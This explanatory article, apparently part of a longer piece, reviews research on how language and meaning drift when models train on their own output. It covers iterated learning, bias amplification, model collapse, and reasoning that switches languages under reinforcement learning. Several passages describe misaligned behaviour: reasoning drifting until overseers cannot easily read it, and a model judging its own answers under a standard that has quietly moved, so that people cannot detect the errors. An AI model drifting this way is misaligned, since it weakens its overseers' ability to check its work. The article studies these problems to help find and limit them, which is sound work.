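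SIL limits drift but doesn't remove its cause. When Lu and colleagues stopped the SIL rounds and continued ordinary task training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving. SIL also didn't improve the picture score, and some of the model's sentences were nonsense. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the model wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a test with 22 people, participants who could see the French preferred the SIL model's English to the original model's in about 60% of comparisons, which could be chance.

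A consistent swap of "left" and "right" would probably survive SIL, because the swapped language is as regular as English and there is no particular reason a short period of imitation would filter it out. SIL is therefore better evidence about structural drift than about drift in meaning. In the follow-up, SIL was also worse than S2P at predicting human translations. Training the teacher with S2P's loss removed the late collapse and gave the best English score, though the combined method still predicted human translations less well than S2P alone.

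### How repeated learning amplifies a bias

SIL borrows from iterated learning, a method that cognitive scientists use to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, a 2024 paper, apply the theory to language models that learn from their own output. In their account, a learner starts with a prior P₀(h), the probability it gives each possible rule or meaning h before seeing any examples. After seeing examples d, it updates by Bayes' rule:

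P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P₀(h).

The learner then adopts the most probable hypothesis h, writes new examples from it, and passes them to the next learner, which starts from the same prior.

Suppose people call an answer "helpful" when it solves the reader's problem. The model's prior probability is 30% for this meaning and 70% for "long and detailed". An example written under either meaning points to that meaning 80% of the time, and each learner sees two examples. If both point to the intended meaning, the learner adopts it, because 0.3 × 0.8² is larger than 0.7 × 0.2². If the examples disagree, they cancel out and the learner adopts "long and detailed", which has the higher prior.

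A learner taught the intended meaning therefore keeps it with probability 0.8² = 64%, and a learner taught the other meaning switches to the intended one with probability 0.2² = 4%. The chance that a learner holds the intended meaning starts at 100% with human examples, falls to 64%, 42%, 29% and 22% over four rounds, and levels off at 10%, well below its prior probability of 30%.

More examples per round greatly slow this drift. With 20 per round, a learner would lose the intended meaning only about once in 400 rounds. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe the general problem that learners are eventually taught nothing they don't already know. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the paper's results, a chain can stay near its starting point if each learner stays close to its teacher and the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number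 of rounds.

Ren and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, their idealised learners all settle on a single hypothesis, one with the highest prior probability among those that pass the loop's filter. The filter can remove a bad meaning only if that meaning affects the result.

In one experiment, four commercial and open models each saw lists of objects, along with whether a light came on, and had to work out what each object did. Each model then wrote new examples for the next round. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the phrase "screen: off" more likely. The eight starting examples fitted rules with and without "screen: off" equally well.

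Without a filter, a version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that explained an average of 5.6 of the eight examples, and 80% of the rules contained "screen: off". When a program checked each rule against the examples, the average rose to 7.4, but all the rules contained "screen: off". In all four models, the bias was at least as common with the checker as without it. The checker made the rules more accurate but couldn't reject biased rules that fitted the examples.

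A similar effect appeared in ordinary preference training, where Llama-2-7B's answers grew longer over repeated rounds as a judge rated them more helpful. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while keeping helpfulness high, but too strong a preference made the answers much less helpful. This remedy also requires someone to notice the bias first.

Real language models aren't perfect Bayesian learners, so the theorem is only a guide to what may happen. Most models of iterated learning also assume that all learners have the same biases, according to the cognitive science encyclopedia OECS, and the effect of mixed biases is an open question. The assumption does fit a loop in which every round starts from the same model.

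### Drift over rounds of self-training

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran such a loop for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original LLaMA-2-7B on them to produce the next model. The language changed even though each round restarted from the original model, because the passages carried the changes forward. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third round.

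They also measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped checking after three rounds would have seen only improvement. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated best for conveying information held the score at 0.48, though verbs still became somewhat more regular.

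The models also lost rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Anna who called" much earlier than plain statements. Guo and colleagues call the first two "pragmatic constructions", but losing them isn't pragmatic drift in the sense of the "Mike has a hat" example. The study measures which forms survive and doesn't test whether people and models still interpret them alike.

A shift in political lean is closer to a change of values. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes an experiment that repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output and measured its political lean with a test built from US political news. The model became more politically skewed with each cycle, especially toward the right. The skew kept growing under three strategies for limiting collapse, even when they worked. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a current one would shift.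 But it is direct evidence that a model can drift even when collapse is prevented.

### Dialects and polarised groups

The forum post *Self-Play By Analogy* makes a similar prediction by comparing self-play to isolated groups of people. An isolated group that plays tic-tac-toe for a year will end up playing it like everyone else, because the rules are plain and bad strategies lose. But over enough time the group will develop its own dialect, because no competition pushes its members to speak like outsiders. A model that talks to itself would likewise drift from human usage as its own text outweighs the original data.

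A second model could translate the dialect, but it would need human data linking the dialect to ordinary language, which would also be scarce.

The post also compares a model talking to itself with group polarisation. People who oppose a minimum wage tend to oppose it more strongly after discussing it among themselves. This happens partly because of social pressure, which the author doesn't expect in an AI, and partly because the group hears a limited pool of arguments, mostly on one side. The model would have the second problem too. The author expects its beliefs to become more consistent rather than more accurate, but is very uncertain about this.

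The comparison to dialects is stronger than the comparison to polarisation. The translation game shows programs developing a private code, and *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) similarly argues that repeated training on model output gradually shapes content to suit models' preferences instead of people's. GPT-2's growing political skew looks like polarisation, but a bias in its prior could produce it without any exchange of arguments. Both comparisons also assume isolation, which replayed human text or an outside test would break, and the author's own remedy is contact with the world.

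### When reasoning changes language

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can make a model's reasoning drift away from readable language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers in the required format, but nothing in the reward controlled the wording of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

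*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measured the same problem in small models, using mathematics problems translated into five languages. After Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the Ukrainian share of its words fell from 82.9% to 0.3% as the model switched to reasoning almost entirely in English.

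A model can drift toward English even when nobody rewards it for using English. Suppose it reasons in Ukrainian 80% of the time and is right half the time, and reasons in English 20% of the time and is right 70% of the time. Its average reward is 0.54. Under the simple update rule given earlier, the score for Ukrainian changes by 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.54) = −0.032 and the score for English by 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.54) = +0.032. English becomes more common, and the next round increases its share further.

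The switch depends on the model, the language and the problems. Llama kept 96% of its words in Japanese after training on Japanese problems. Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept 94% in Korean after training on grade-school problems, but only 14.5% when the training set also included harder problems. Its accuracy on MATH in Korean was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. In the Ukrainian run, a reward for staying in the target language almost completely prevented the switch but reduced the accuracy gain.

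These results show that training for correct answers can make reasoning harder for its intended readers to check. They don't show that words acquired new meanings, since the reasoning was still in ordinary English. STaR's arithmetic is closer to a loss of meaning because the written working became meaningless, but the text might have become empty rather than turned into a private code. Telling the two apart would require changing parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes systematically.

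### When the model sets its own standard

Meaning can drift further under amplification when the same model interprets the question, answers its parts and judges the result. For the transit designs in Christiano's proposal, suppose one sub-question is which homes have an "accessible" stop. People mean a stop within 300 metres, but the model interprets the word a little more loosely after each round of training, raising its limit by 5%. The limit is 489 metres after ten rounds and 796 metres after 20.

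If the same model answers and judges, it applies the same limit both times, so every answer passes. Comparing each model with the previous one doesn't help much either. If homes are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 metres from a stop, successive models agree on at least 96% of them in every round, but the twentieth model disagrees with people on about half.

The example assumes that every shift goes in the same direction, as it would if a bias in the prior caused it. Random shifts would partly cancel. Unlike in the earlier example of an evaluator's blind spot, the standard itself moves here, so the evaluator makes no mistakes by its own definition.

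IDA keeps a person at the top of the tree, which helps only if that person checks what the terms in the answers mean. Someone who reads that 90% of homes have an accessible stop would combine that figure with others in good faith, and would find the problem only by asking how far the stops are from the homes. None of the experiments above used a loop that splits questions, so it is unknown how quickly such a shift in meaning would grow in practice.

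### Which anchors catch which drift

An anchor is anything that ties the model to human use while training continues. The common ones work against different kinds of drift.

| Anchor | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human judgements | Detect it easily | Detect it if people can compare the words with the facts | Detect it if people have to act on the message |
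| Replayed human text | Limits it | Limits it for the words and uses in the text | Has little direct effect |
| Penalty for distance from the starting model | Limits it | Limits it if both models see the same input | Limits it weakly |
| Exact checkers | Miss it unless they check the wording | Detect it only if it changes a checked result | Miss it if the task still succeeds |
| Restarts | Undo changes in the parameters | Undo them unless the new data carries them | Undo them unless the new data or the partner carries them |

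Fresh human judgements are the only anchor here that can directly detect all three kinds of drift, but they depend on giving people the right task. People will approve "Mike has a hat" if asked to rate its grammar and truth, but will fail if they have to pick the scene from it. Human players can also learn a model's habits, so Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several models to prevent this. Rare changes take many checks to find. If one message in 20 has drifted, 50 random checks have a 92% chance of including at least one drifted message, but the chance falls to 5% if only one in 1,000 has drifted.

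Training on replayed text does not penalize a private convention that is compatible with the text. In the scene-picking game, a speaker that kept training on human captions scored 90% with its partner and 69% with people. Freezing the captioning model worked better with people. The speaker drew 20 captions from the frozen model and learned only which to send, and the best version scored 83% with its partner and 86% with people. But this speaker can only send captions that the frozen model would write.

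A penalty for distance usually measures the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over what the new model writes. Suppose the starting model says "left" 90% of the time when the ball is on the left. After a swap it says "right" 90% of the time, and the penalty is

0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9) ≈ 1.76,

compared with zero for no change. But suppose the comparison is with a language model that can't see the ball, and the ball is on each side equally often. That model gives each word 50%, so the penalty is about 0.37 both before and after the swap, and it does nothing to discourage the swap. A penalty of the first kind raised the human score of Lazaridou and colleagues' fine-tuned speaker from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% of the original captioning model.

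Such a penalty also applies equally to useful and harmful changes, so developers often keep it weak or move the reference. DeepSeek moved the reference about 25 times during R1-Zero's run. If a word's use shifted two percentage points in the same direction between replacements, it could move about 50 points over such a run without ever being more than two points from the current reference.

Exact checkers keep the meaning of what they check fixed. Lean's definitions don't change during training, so a model can't gradually redefine "prime number" in a formal proof. The model can still change how it translates people's questions into Lean or explains its results in English. Training with an exact checker can even cause structural drift, since the switch from Ukrainian to English happened when correct answers were the reward.

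How much a restart helps depends on the data the model trains on afterwards, as the ten rounds by Guo and colleagues showed. Restarts can also erase progress, and when Lu and colleagues reset the student to the starting model in every round, the task score soon stopped rising. DeepSeek combined restarts with human correction. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), annotators corrected some of R1-Zero's reasoning before R1 learned from it, and a later stage of training began again from DeepSeek-V3-Base.
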